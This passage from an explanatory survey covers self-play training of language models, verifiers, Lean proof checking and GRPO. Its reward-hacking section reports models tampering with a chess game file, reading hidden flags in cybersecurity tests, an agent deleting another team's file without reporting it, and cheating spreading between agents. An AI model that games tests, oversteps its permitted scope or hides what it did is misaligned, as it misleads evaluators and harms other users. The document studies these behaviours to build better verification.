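minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The total can't fall below zero.

Suppose the solver gets 2 of 8 attempts right. In Absolute Zero, the proposer earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In R-Zero, the reward depends on how many of the six wrong attempts agree. If they are all different, the correct answer is the most common one, so p̂ is 2/8 = 0.25 and the Challenger earns 0.5. If four of them agree, p̂ is 4/8 = 0.5, the Challenger earns the maximum of 1, and the Solver would then train on the wrong answer.

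| Correct attempts | Absolute Zero's proposer | R-Zero's Challenger, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The top row has a range because p̂ can never be zero, since at least one attempt always matches the most common answer. Eight different wrong answers give a p̂ of 1/8 and a reward of 0.25. If all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, the reward is 0, as it would be if they were all right.

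The two rewards also peak at different levels of difficulty. R-Zero's is highest when half of the attempts agree, for much the same reason that an equal opponent is useful. With eight attempts, Absolute Zero's is highest, at 0.875, when the solver gets the exercise right once. This pushes the proposer towards harder exercises but also makes the reward depend more on luck. A solver with a 5% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts only about a third of the time.

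In the experiments, Huang and colleagues generated 8,000 candidate questions per round. The Solver answered each question ten times, and the researchers kept the questions on which three to seven answers matched. According to the *R-Zero* project page, the average mathematics score of a model with 4 billion weights rose from 42.6 to 48.1 after one round, 48.4 after two and 49.1 after three. Training on questions from an untrained Challenger raised the score only to 44.4, so most of the gain depended on training the Challenger. The score of a model with 8 billion weights rose from 49.2 to 54.7, and questions from an untrained Challenger accounted for about half of that gain.

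Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on the same models. R-Zero did better in mathematics, by 3.5 points on the smaller model and 1.0 on the larger. This comparison is weak evidence about which reward formula is better, because R-Zero trains on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero trains on programs. On tests of general reasoning, Absolute Zero was ahead with one of the four models. R-Zero also trains on its own majority answers, some of which are wrong. VentureBeat reports that 79% of them were correct in the first round, and that the share fell as the questions got harder. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) changes the reward by using several variants of the Solver and adding a term for how much they disagree.

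### Self-guided self-play: hard problems that lead somewhere

A theorem can be hard to prove because it contains a difficult idea, or because its statement is long and awkward. A reward based only on the solver's success rate treats both the same. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in formal mathematics, where a program called Lean checks every step of a proof. The goal was for a model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems. When every attempt at a theorem fails, ordinary reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce, so the method generates easier theorems that might lead towards it.

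The method uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that had already had extensive training in Lean. For each unsolved target, the *Conjecturer* writes a related but simpler theorem. The *Solver* makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The *Guide*, whose weights stay frozen during this process, scores how closely the new theorem relates to its target and how cleanly it is stated. The Conjecturer's reward is

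R = R_solve × R_guide.

R_solve is 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero, except that the easiest 30% of theorems in each batch also get zero. If the Solver proves a theorem in 2 of 8 attempts and the Guide gives it 0.5, the Conjecturer earns 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, provided the theorem is not among the easiest 30%. Because the reward is the product of the two scores, the Conjecturer earns little for a hard theorem unrelated to the target.

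One target concerned the sides of a triangle, and its proof had to handle different orderings of their lengths separately. Late in training, the Conjecturer wrote a version that assumed one particular ordering, a reasonable first step. In a run without the Guide, the Conjecturer turned the same target into a convoluted statement of alternatives joined by "or". Eventually more than 80% of the theorems from that run had conclusions of this kind, compared with less than 10% of the targets. The average conclusion was also nearly ten times as long as in the targets. The Solver proved many of these theorems, but they didn't help it much with the targets.

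Even so, the Guide had a modest effect on the number of targets solved. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of targets it would eventually solve, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without. They advise caution about differences under 1.1 percentage points. Showing the Conjecturer the unsolved targets mattered more. When they removed both the targets and the Guide, the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. They also tried a frozen Conjecturer, similar to the frozen language model that produced practice problems for DeepMind's AlphaProof. This helped somewhat, but the Solver soon mastered most of the problems the frozen model could write.

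Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the targets unproved after 4 million attempts. The full self-guided system proved almost a tenth of these, though it took 8 million attempts. After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-weight model had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-weight model from the same family did with four attempts at each. This shows how much a long run can improve a small model's results on a fixed set of problems, but not that the smaller model is the better prover in general, because by then it had made over a thousand attempts at each unsolved target and had trained on the results.

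The targets came from human mathematics problems, from school to undergraduate level, that software had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues also influenced the Guide's standards. They read the theorems from a long trial run, noted their flaws, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to give lower scores to theorems with those flaws. They expect that a frozen Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the Solver improves.

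*CompassPlay* (2026) uses the same targets but replaces the Guide's judgment with a measurement. It computes how training on a new theorem would change the Solver's weights, and compares this with the change that would come from training on a verified proof of a related target. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) addresses the problem of needlessly complex theorems by increasing variety. It represents theorems as a network that links similar ones, and proposes a way for the Conjecturer to spread its output more widely across that network.

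### SPADE: generating whole environments

An exercise in Absolute Zero ends after one answer, but many useful tasks take several steps, and each step changes the situation. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes Python programs that serve as complete environments for such tasks. Each program has a *reset* function, which sets up a new game, and a *step* function, which takes the player's action, updates the game and returns a reward. The simplest example is a word-guessing game with six tries. The same model designs the environments and learns by acting in them. As the designer, it writes both the problem and the test, because the reward is part of the program.

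An environment that the agent always fails may be just beyond its ability, or it may be impossible. To distinguish these cases, the designer also writes a hint that explains the main idea without giving away the answer. The agent plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. Liu and colleagues call the difference in average reward the *regret*. In one generated environment, the hint raised the average from 0 to 1, so the regret was 1. In another, it raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, for a regret of 0.35. An impossible environment has zero regret because no hint can help.

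In practice, regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on how often the agent wins, and is highest when it wins between 40% and 60% of its games. If the agent won 2 of 8 games (25%), the designer would earn only some of the win-rate part of the reward.

Liu and colleagues started from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion weights. They gave the designer a list of skills to cover, such as spatial reasoning, and a memory of earlier environments and their scores. The designer also drew on 15,000 mathematics and science documents, including textbooks and physics forums. These documents made the environments much more varied, raising the diversity score from 0.04 to 0.68 on a scale where 1 means that every environment is completely different.

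The largest model's average score on eight tests rose from 50.2 to 58.3. Human-engineered environments with adjustable difficulty raised the same model's score to 53.0, and a fixed set that the model had written beforehand raised it only to 51.4. A model can therefore gain little from environments it writes itself if they do not change as it learns. The biggest gains were on puzzles similar to the generated games, including 18.3 points on one set of mathematical puzzles. On two mathematics competitions the gains were 1.3 and 0.9 points, and for the two smaller models the human-engineered environments worked better on these tests. The designer aimed for environments that the agent would win between 20% and 80% of the time, but even late in training only about a third met that target.

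In a second experiment, the designer wrote simulated software tools connected to a database, with user requests that arrived one at a time. The largest model's score on a test of multi-step tool use rose from 62.0 to 75.9. Liu and colleagues found that the model improved more on tests that more closely resembled the generated environments.

Other systems apply the proposer-and-solver arrangement to different kinds of tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses it to train agents that search for information. In *MM-Zero* (2026), the proposer describes a picture and writes questions about it, a coder writes a program that draws the picture, and a solver answers the questions. The survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that research on self-play with language models was concentrated in areas such as programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked.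 *J-Zero* (2026) attempts to extend self-play to tasks without checkable answers by training a judge model alongside the challenger and solver.

### Human data in "zero data" systems

A language model that invents questions without seeing any examples still draws on its pretraining. Yu and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 questions each this way, and the resulting collections differed markedly. They measured variety with a score that estimates how many distinct kinds of question a collection contains. The most varied of these collections scored 12.0. When the prompts drew on a set of 175 human-selected tasks, the score reached 29.1, higher than the set's own 20.0. A few examples from people can therefore affect far more of the training data than their number suggests, and simply counting the questions would overstate how much of the data is the model's own.

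A system can avoid this influence by starting without a pretrained model or a library of human proofs. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes an agent that begins with three axioms and one rule of inference. When its search for a proof reaches some other formula along the way, the steps so far prove that formula, so the agent can learn from them even if the original search fails. People chose the axioms and the rule, much as they supplied AlphaGo Zero with the rules of Go. The drawback is that the agent can discover theorems only within that one formal system.

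## How results are tested without a human judge

A self-generated exercise is useful only if something can check the answer. The systems described so far use a Python executor, Lean or a vote among the model's own attempts. The update then makes any answer that passes more likely, whether it is right or wrong, so what the loop can learn depends on the verifier.

### Seven kinds of verifier

The table runs roughly from the strictest kind to the loosest.

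| Verifier | What a pass certifies | Main cost | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game rules | The player won under these rules | Almost nothing | Hardly ever, unless the player can tamper with the game |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Writing the proof as code | The statement may not be the intended one |
| Program tests | The output was right for the inputs tried | Writing the tests | Faults in untested cases get through |
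| Simulator | The action works in the simulated world | Building the simulator, computing time | The real world differs |
| Physical measurement | The instrument gave this reading | Time, materials, wear | Noise, or a reading of the wrong quantity |
| Agreement among a model's own answers | The model often gives this answer | Several attempts per question | Consistent mistakes pass |
| Judgement by another model | The judge scores this answer highly | Training and running the judge | It rewards length, layout or a confident tone |

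A strict verifier does not necessarily provide much information about the world. The result of a Go game is beyond dispute but concerns only Go, whereas a strain gauge measures a real piece of metal, though with small errors.

Even the rules of a game fail as a test if the player can alter the game's files. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which language models had to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. The models could edit the file that stored the position of the pieces. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs. AlphaGo Zero could not cheat this way because it could only make legal moves.

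A simulator replaces the world with equations that someone wrote. If its floor has more friction than a real one, a simulated robot may learn a walk that slips on real tiles. Measuring real objects avoids this problem but adds noise. Suppose a loop makes 1,000 alloys, all with a strength of 100, and tests each one once with an instrument whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest reading will be about 106. A loop that keeps the best result will learn from that alloy's recipe, although it is no better than the other 999. Measuring the leading candidates again would reveal the mistake, but a single laboratory reading can take hours.

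Checking whether a model's own answers agree uses no outside information, so it cannot correct a mistake the model makes consistently. R-Zero's majority vote has this weakness. Yu and colleagues show that the gains can run out quickly when a model trains repeatedly on labels it produced itself. In their example, the score of a mathematics model with 7 billion weights rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further rounds improved it little or made it worse. They suggest that errors in the labels had accumulated.

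### What a proof checker certifies

Lean, which appeared in 2013, is a programming language and proof assistant. A user writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This addresses a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the "trust bottleneck": no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on.

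Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, does the final check. A fault in the kernel could let a false proof through, and Lean's developers published an analysis of one such fault in August 2026. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that users can export a proof and check it independently, so they do not have to rely on one program.

It is harder to ensure that the formal statement says what was intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A missing condition is more dangerous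 when it makes the theorem easier than the intended one, because Lean will correctly certify a proof of the easier theorem, and only someone who reads the statement can notice the error.

Reading a formal theorem statement may take a lot of work. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's standard library. A system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. A garbled classification would probably be false and therefore unprovable.

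Checking large proofs also takes powerful computers. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. A person the company asked to look at it ran out of memory on their own machine and had to use one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking ordinary papers has become much easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own results.

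### AlphaProof: learning from a strict test

DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, got its reward from Lean. It treated proving a theorem as a one-player game. A position was the list of claims that still needed proof, a move was a line of Lean code, and the player won when the list was empty.

DeepMind first trained a network on human data, starting with code and mathematical text and then using about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians. The network could then suggest reasonable next lines for a proof, but there were too few formal problems for a long run of reinforcement learning. DeepMind therefore had another language model translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, often in several versions.

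1. AlphaProof takes a formal statement and tries to prove or disprove it, using a search like AlphaZero's. The network suggests promising lines and estimates how far each position is from a finished proof.
2. Lean checks each line and updates the list of remaining claims.
3. When the search completes a proof, the network trains on it, much as AlphaGo Zero's network trained on finished games, and then guides searches for harder theorems.

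According to Silver and Sutton, the loop generated about a hundred million proofs beyond those it started from. Mistakes in translation did little harm during training. If the translator dropped a condition, the result was a different problem, but AlphaProof could still prove or disprove it, and Lean could still check the proof correctly. An accurate translation matters much more when someone wants the answer to a particular question.

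In July 2024 DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students with six problems worth seven points each. People translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42, which is a silver-medal score one point below gold. Every solution earned full marks, which was expected for AlphaProof's solutions because Lean had accepted its proofs.

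The systems took up to three days on some problems, much longer than the two sessions of four and a half hours that contestants get. During that time, AlphaProof continued to learn by generating variants of a contest problem and training on those it could prove. It could do this without human supervision because the strict test confirmed that the proofs were right.

### The 722 manuscripts

By 2026, AI systems were proving research results, but developers did not always release formal proofs. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reported that each solution came with a Lean certificate and that the computing for all ten cost about $2,000.

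OpenAI's next release, on October 6, was far larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company included Lean versions of many proofs and planned to add more. Xena reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code.

A paper with "some Lean code" may not have had its main result checked. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, in a manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem.

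The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean would have rejected a proof with a wrong sign at a necessary step. But the withdrawals are weak statistical evidence for formal checking, because all three resulted from one mistake among roughly 400 papers without code.

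A formal proof can also cover a release's central result while leaving out much of the accompanying work. In December, OpenAI posted six papers claiming a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space would disprove the conjecture. The release includes a Lean proof, and a separate build report records that Lean accepted its central theorem, which concerns one counterexample. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that OpenAI also claims in the papers that there are infinitely many such spaces.

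### A test with a small leak

Program tests are faster to write than formal proofs, but they usually let some wrong answers through. Suppose a test passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the solver is right with probability p and the test passes a share f of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

The next table applies this to 10,000 attempts, with f fixed at 0.02.

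| Solver is right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 5% of the time | 500 | 190 | 72% |
| 0.5% of the time | 50 | 199 | 20% |

The test is the same in every row and passes 2% of wrong answers. This barely matters on easy problems, because wrong answers are less common. On hard problems, nearly every attempt is wrong, so the wrong answers that pass can outnumber the right ones. The two are about equal when the solver's success rate is also roughly 2%.

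A test must therefore become stricter as the problems get harder. To bring the bottom row back up to 72%, the leak would have to shrink from 2% to about 0.19%. Proposers that aim for moderately difficult exercises are less affected. Absolute Zero's proposer gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, and at that rate about 88% of the accepted answers would be right. But the most interesting problems are often those the system almost never solves. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the test will accept about 20 wrong answers for each right one. This is why long searches such as AlphaProof's need a checker that accepts almost no wrong answers.

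Adding a second check only for the attempts that pass may also help, and would take fewer resources. In the bottom row, only 249 of the 10,000 attempts pass, so the second check could be slow and resource-intensive, or even done by a person.

Measured leaks can be much larger than 2%. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. In such tasks, the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string called a flag. The test checks only whether the string is correct, not how the solver got it. Some models searched the web for published solutions or read the flag from the test system's files. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Here f, the share of attempts without an honest solution that still passed, was about a fifth.

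Earlier audits found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by the US standards agency NIST that found it in 0.3% of all logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. Kouremetis's own figure is a share of passes, but even as a share of all attempts it is about 15%. NIST analysed historical data from different sets of models and had people confirm each successful case that its tool detected. It also warned that the tool could miss some cases.

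### Judging work that has no single right answer

An essay has no test cases, so developers often have a second language model score it. These judges can mistake surface features for quality. Yu and colleagues tested this by asking nine models to pick the better answer in each of 150 pairs, chosen so that length, formatting or tone might mislead them. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.1 was right 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 36%, so the misleading features often outweighed the content.

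Every judge did better when given a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for the task. With rubrics, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each picked the better answer 75% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, the best judge, reached 84%, so it still preferred the worse answer about one time in six. The improvement supports rubric-based rewards, which use such criteria to score answers during training, but the pairs were deliberately difficult and there were only 50 for each kind of bias. If people write the rubrics, the scoring also still depends partly on human judgement.

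A frozen judge's scores also stop showing how to improve once the solver's answers are all good enough to get similar scores. Two systems from 2026 try to avoid this, one by removing the judge and the other by training it.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, replace the judge with a measurement of how much a hint changes a model's mind, so to speak. A Proposer writes a question and a hint. A Generator first answers the question without the hint, and the program then computes how probable each token of that answer is with and without it. The signal, called Hint-δ, is the average over the answer's tokens of

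log p(token without the hint) − log p(token with the hint).

A token whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when the hint is present adds 0.69 to the Hint-δ score, while a token whose probability doesn't change adds zero. The Proposer receives a higher reward for questions and hints that make the Generator's first answer less probable. In the second half of each round, the Generator answers again with the hint, and training makes the hinted answer more probable relative to the unhinted one. This training uses only the pairs in the lower half of Hint-δ scores, because very large shifts can make it unstable.

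Huang and colleagues anticipated several ways to game the signal. They average over tokens so that longer answers don't raise the Proposer's reward, and they subtract penalties for hints over 200 characters and for repetitive questions. A more basic problem remains, because Hint-δ measures change, not improvement. A hint that Sydney is the capital of Australia could make the correct answer, Canberra, look unlikely, and training would then push the Generator towards the mistake. The paper's mathematical guarantee therefore requires that the hinted answer is usually the better one. In their experiments, G-Zero's gains included 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, and 5.21 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

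*J-Zero* keeps a judge and trains it along with a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger writes tasks on which the Solver gets low scores, and the Solver learns to raise its scores. The Judge then learns from pairs of answers, using the same formula as InstructGPT's reward model to turn score differences into preferences. If the Judge picked the better answer in each pair itself, it would only reinforce its existing preferences. The system therefore uses two kinds of pairs where the way the answers were produced suggests which is better.

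- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

To test these assumptions, J-Zero's developers used an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, to compare the answers in each pair. The Solver's answer won 87.9% of the decided comparisons at first and about 66% later. The assembled answer won 21.1% in the first round, more than half from the fourth round, and eventually 70 to 80%. So for the first three rounds, most labels of the second kind were wrong by the outside model's standard, and the Judge depended on the first kind.

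The table gives average scores for versions of the same starting model, which has 4 billion weights.

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. A version of J-Zero with a frozen judge kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off, which fits the idea that a fixed judge eventually can no longer make useful distinctions. But the frozen version still achieved most of the gain, with 7.8 of the 9.5 points on checkable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 on open-ended ones.

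The comparison with G-Zero is also uneven because J-Zero started with an existing reward model of 8 billion weights, trained on preference data that people and AI had curated together. "Zero data" here means that the loop itself added no outside data. AI models also grade open-ended benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, where J-Zero's score rose most, from 6.2 to 28.6. Some of that rise may come from answers that appeal to AI judges in general, rather than from better writing. Human ratings would help to separate the two.

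### Reward hacking and how often it happens

Training can make a small leak in a test larger. In the hardest row of the leaky-test example, 199 wrong answers and 50 right ones each earned the same reward, so the update makes both groups more likely. If the wrong answers share a trick, such as detecting the test inputs and printing the expected outputs, the system can learn the trick faster than the task. The share of wrong answers that pass then rises above 2%, because the solver no longer makes its mistakes at random. Reward hacking can arise this way without any instruction to cheat.

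The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often finished models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

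The table shows the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
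| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The spread is too wide to be due to chance, and it shows that current training does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Small differences near the top mean much less. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also average 0.8%. The rates also depend on which scenarios were chosen, so they do not predict how often a model will cheat elsewhere.

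The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five frontier models in its cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute counts a model as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. When researchers asked the models about this behaviour afterwards, their answers described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute used a language model to search the records for cheating, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases.

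Cheating can also spread beyond the original task. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. The harm can also extend outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Better tests, held-out checks and several verifiers

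Telling a model not to cheat helps, but not reliably. Kouremetis tried a plain instruction and then a longer one that listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the strictest instruction, eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four showed increases. The cheating methods also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system.

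Developers can keep the solver from looking up the answers by running it on a machine without web access, storing the answers on a different machine, and letting only the scorer read them. They can also test the intended result more directly. For the shared software store, they would check that space is free and that every file in use is still there. But someone has to think of each loophole, while a solver that makes millions of attempts may find one by accident.

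Held-out checks catch some loopholes that nobody foresaw. A program that memorises the visible test cases will fail on cases the solver has never seen. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. But if developers repeatedly use the hidden score to choose between versions of a system, they gradually select versions that suit the hidden cases, even if the system never reads them. This happens faster if the hidden score becomes part of the reward.

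Several verifiers together can be much stricter than one. If two tests each pass 2% of wrong answers, and their errors are independent, only 0.04% of wrong answers pass both. For the solver that is right 0.5% of the time, the share of correct answers among those accepted rises from 20% to about 93%. If the same wrong answers pass both tests, the share stays at 20%. Two language models that both rate long answers more highly are closer to the second case. Combining verifiers that fail in different ways works better, such as hidden program tests and a monitor that examines how the solver reached its result.

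Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading when agents share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, with no earlier work to see. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one.

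The effect carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different task with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started from an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In some experiments Vaid changed only the label and left the cheat visible, so the results suggest that seeing a cheat matters even when the verifier has rejected it. Deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would therefore be safer than marking it as rejected.

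## How test results change the system

A test result has a lasting effect only if the system stores something from it. Training can store it in the weights, where it affects every later answer but nobody can read it directly. A system can also save a note to memory and later load it into its context, the text a language model processes as it writes. People can read, correct or delete such a note, but it has no effect unless the system loads it. Some agents store results by rewriting their own code.

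### Keeping only the successes

The simplest way to turn results into new weights is *expert iteration*.

1. The model writes several answers to each problem.
2. A verifier checks them, and the program discards those that fail.
3. Training adjusts the weights on the remaining answers, with the same loss as for human demonstrations.
4. The improved model writes the next batch.

The "expert" is whatever produces better answers than the network does alone. In AlphaGo Zero, this was the search. Here, it is the model combined with the verifier. If the model gets two of eight attempts right, filtering leaves only those two, as long as the verifier makes no mistakes.

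Under this method, the model learns nothing from failed attempts. The training set also overrepresents easy problems, because a problem solved in all eight attempts supplies eight examples, while one solved only once supplies one. Developers can limit this by capping the number of answers they keep per problem.

### GRPO: comparing answers within a group

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) learns from failures too. Like the update in the median exercise, it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward r_i, but it then divides by the standard deviation. The resulting multiplier is called the answer's *advantage*:

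A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

In the median exercise, the multipliers were 0.75 for the two correct programs and −0.25 for the six faulty ones. GRPO would divide these by the exercise's standard deviation, 0.433, to get 1.73 and −0.58.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
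| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect, but a group with no successes has none. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls these zero-advantage groups and points out that they arise mostly on problems just beyond the model's ability. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group about 92% of the time.

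The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is the group's average of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − βD.

Here ρ_i is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that drift. The clip stops one batch from changing the model too much. If ε is 0.2, the objective stops rewarding further increases once a right answer has become 20% more probable. In absolute terms, this limit is tightest for rare outputs. An output with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% in a batch, but one that starts at 0.001% can reach only 0.0012%.

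### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero from its pretrained V3 base model, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. The prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A program checked the answer against a known solution or a set of test cases, and gave one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models at this stage because it had seen models learn to exploit them.

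Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each question several times and only its most common answer counted. Both scores after training were well above the average human competitor's score.

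The answers also became much longer, because the model increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the passages where it did this. Nobody had written examples of such reasoning for this stage of training. But the base model had been pretrained on a great deal of human reasoning and could already solve some AIME problems, so the groups of answers it generated would often have included a correct one to reinforce.

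R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the finished model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before running reinforcement learning. It then filtered the resulting model's answers, as in expert iteration, and fine-tuned on the best ones along with other kinds of text. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a later update, gives the size of that mixture as about 800,000 samples. A second round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and safety.

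### Better reliability or new abilities?

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it became more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

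Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, A and B, in 5% of attempts. Its average pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, it solves A in 60% of attempts and never solves B. Average pass@1 has risen to 30%, while pass@256 has fallen to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks only once, but it can solve fewer problems.

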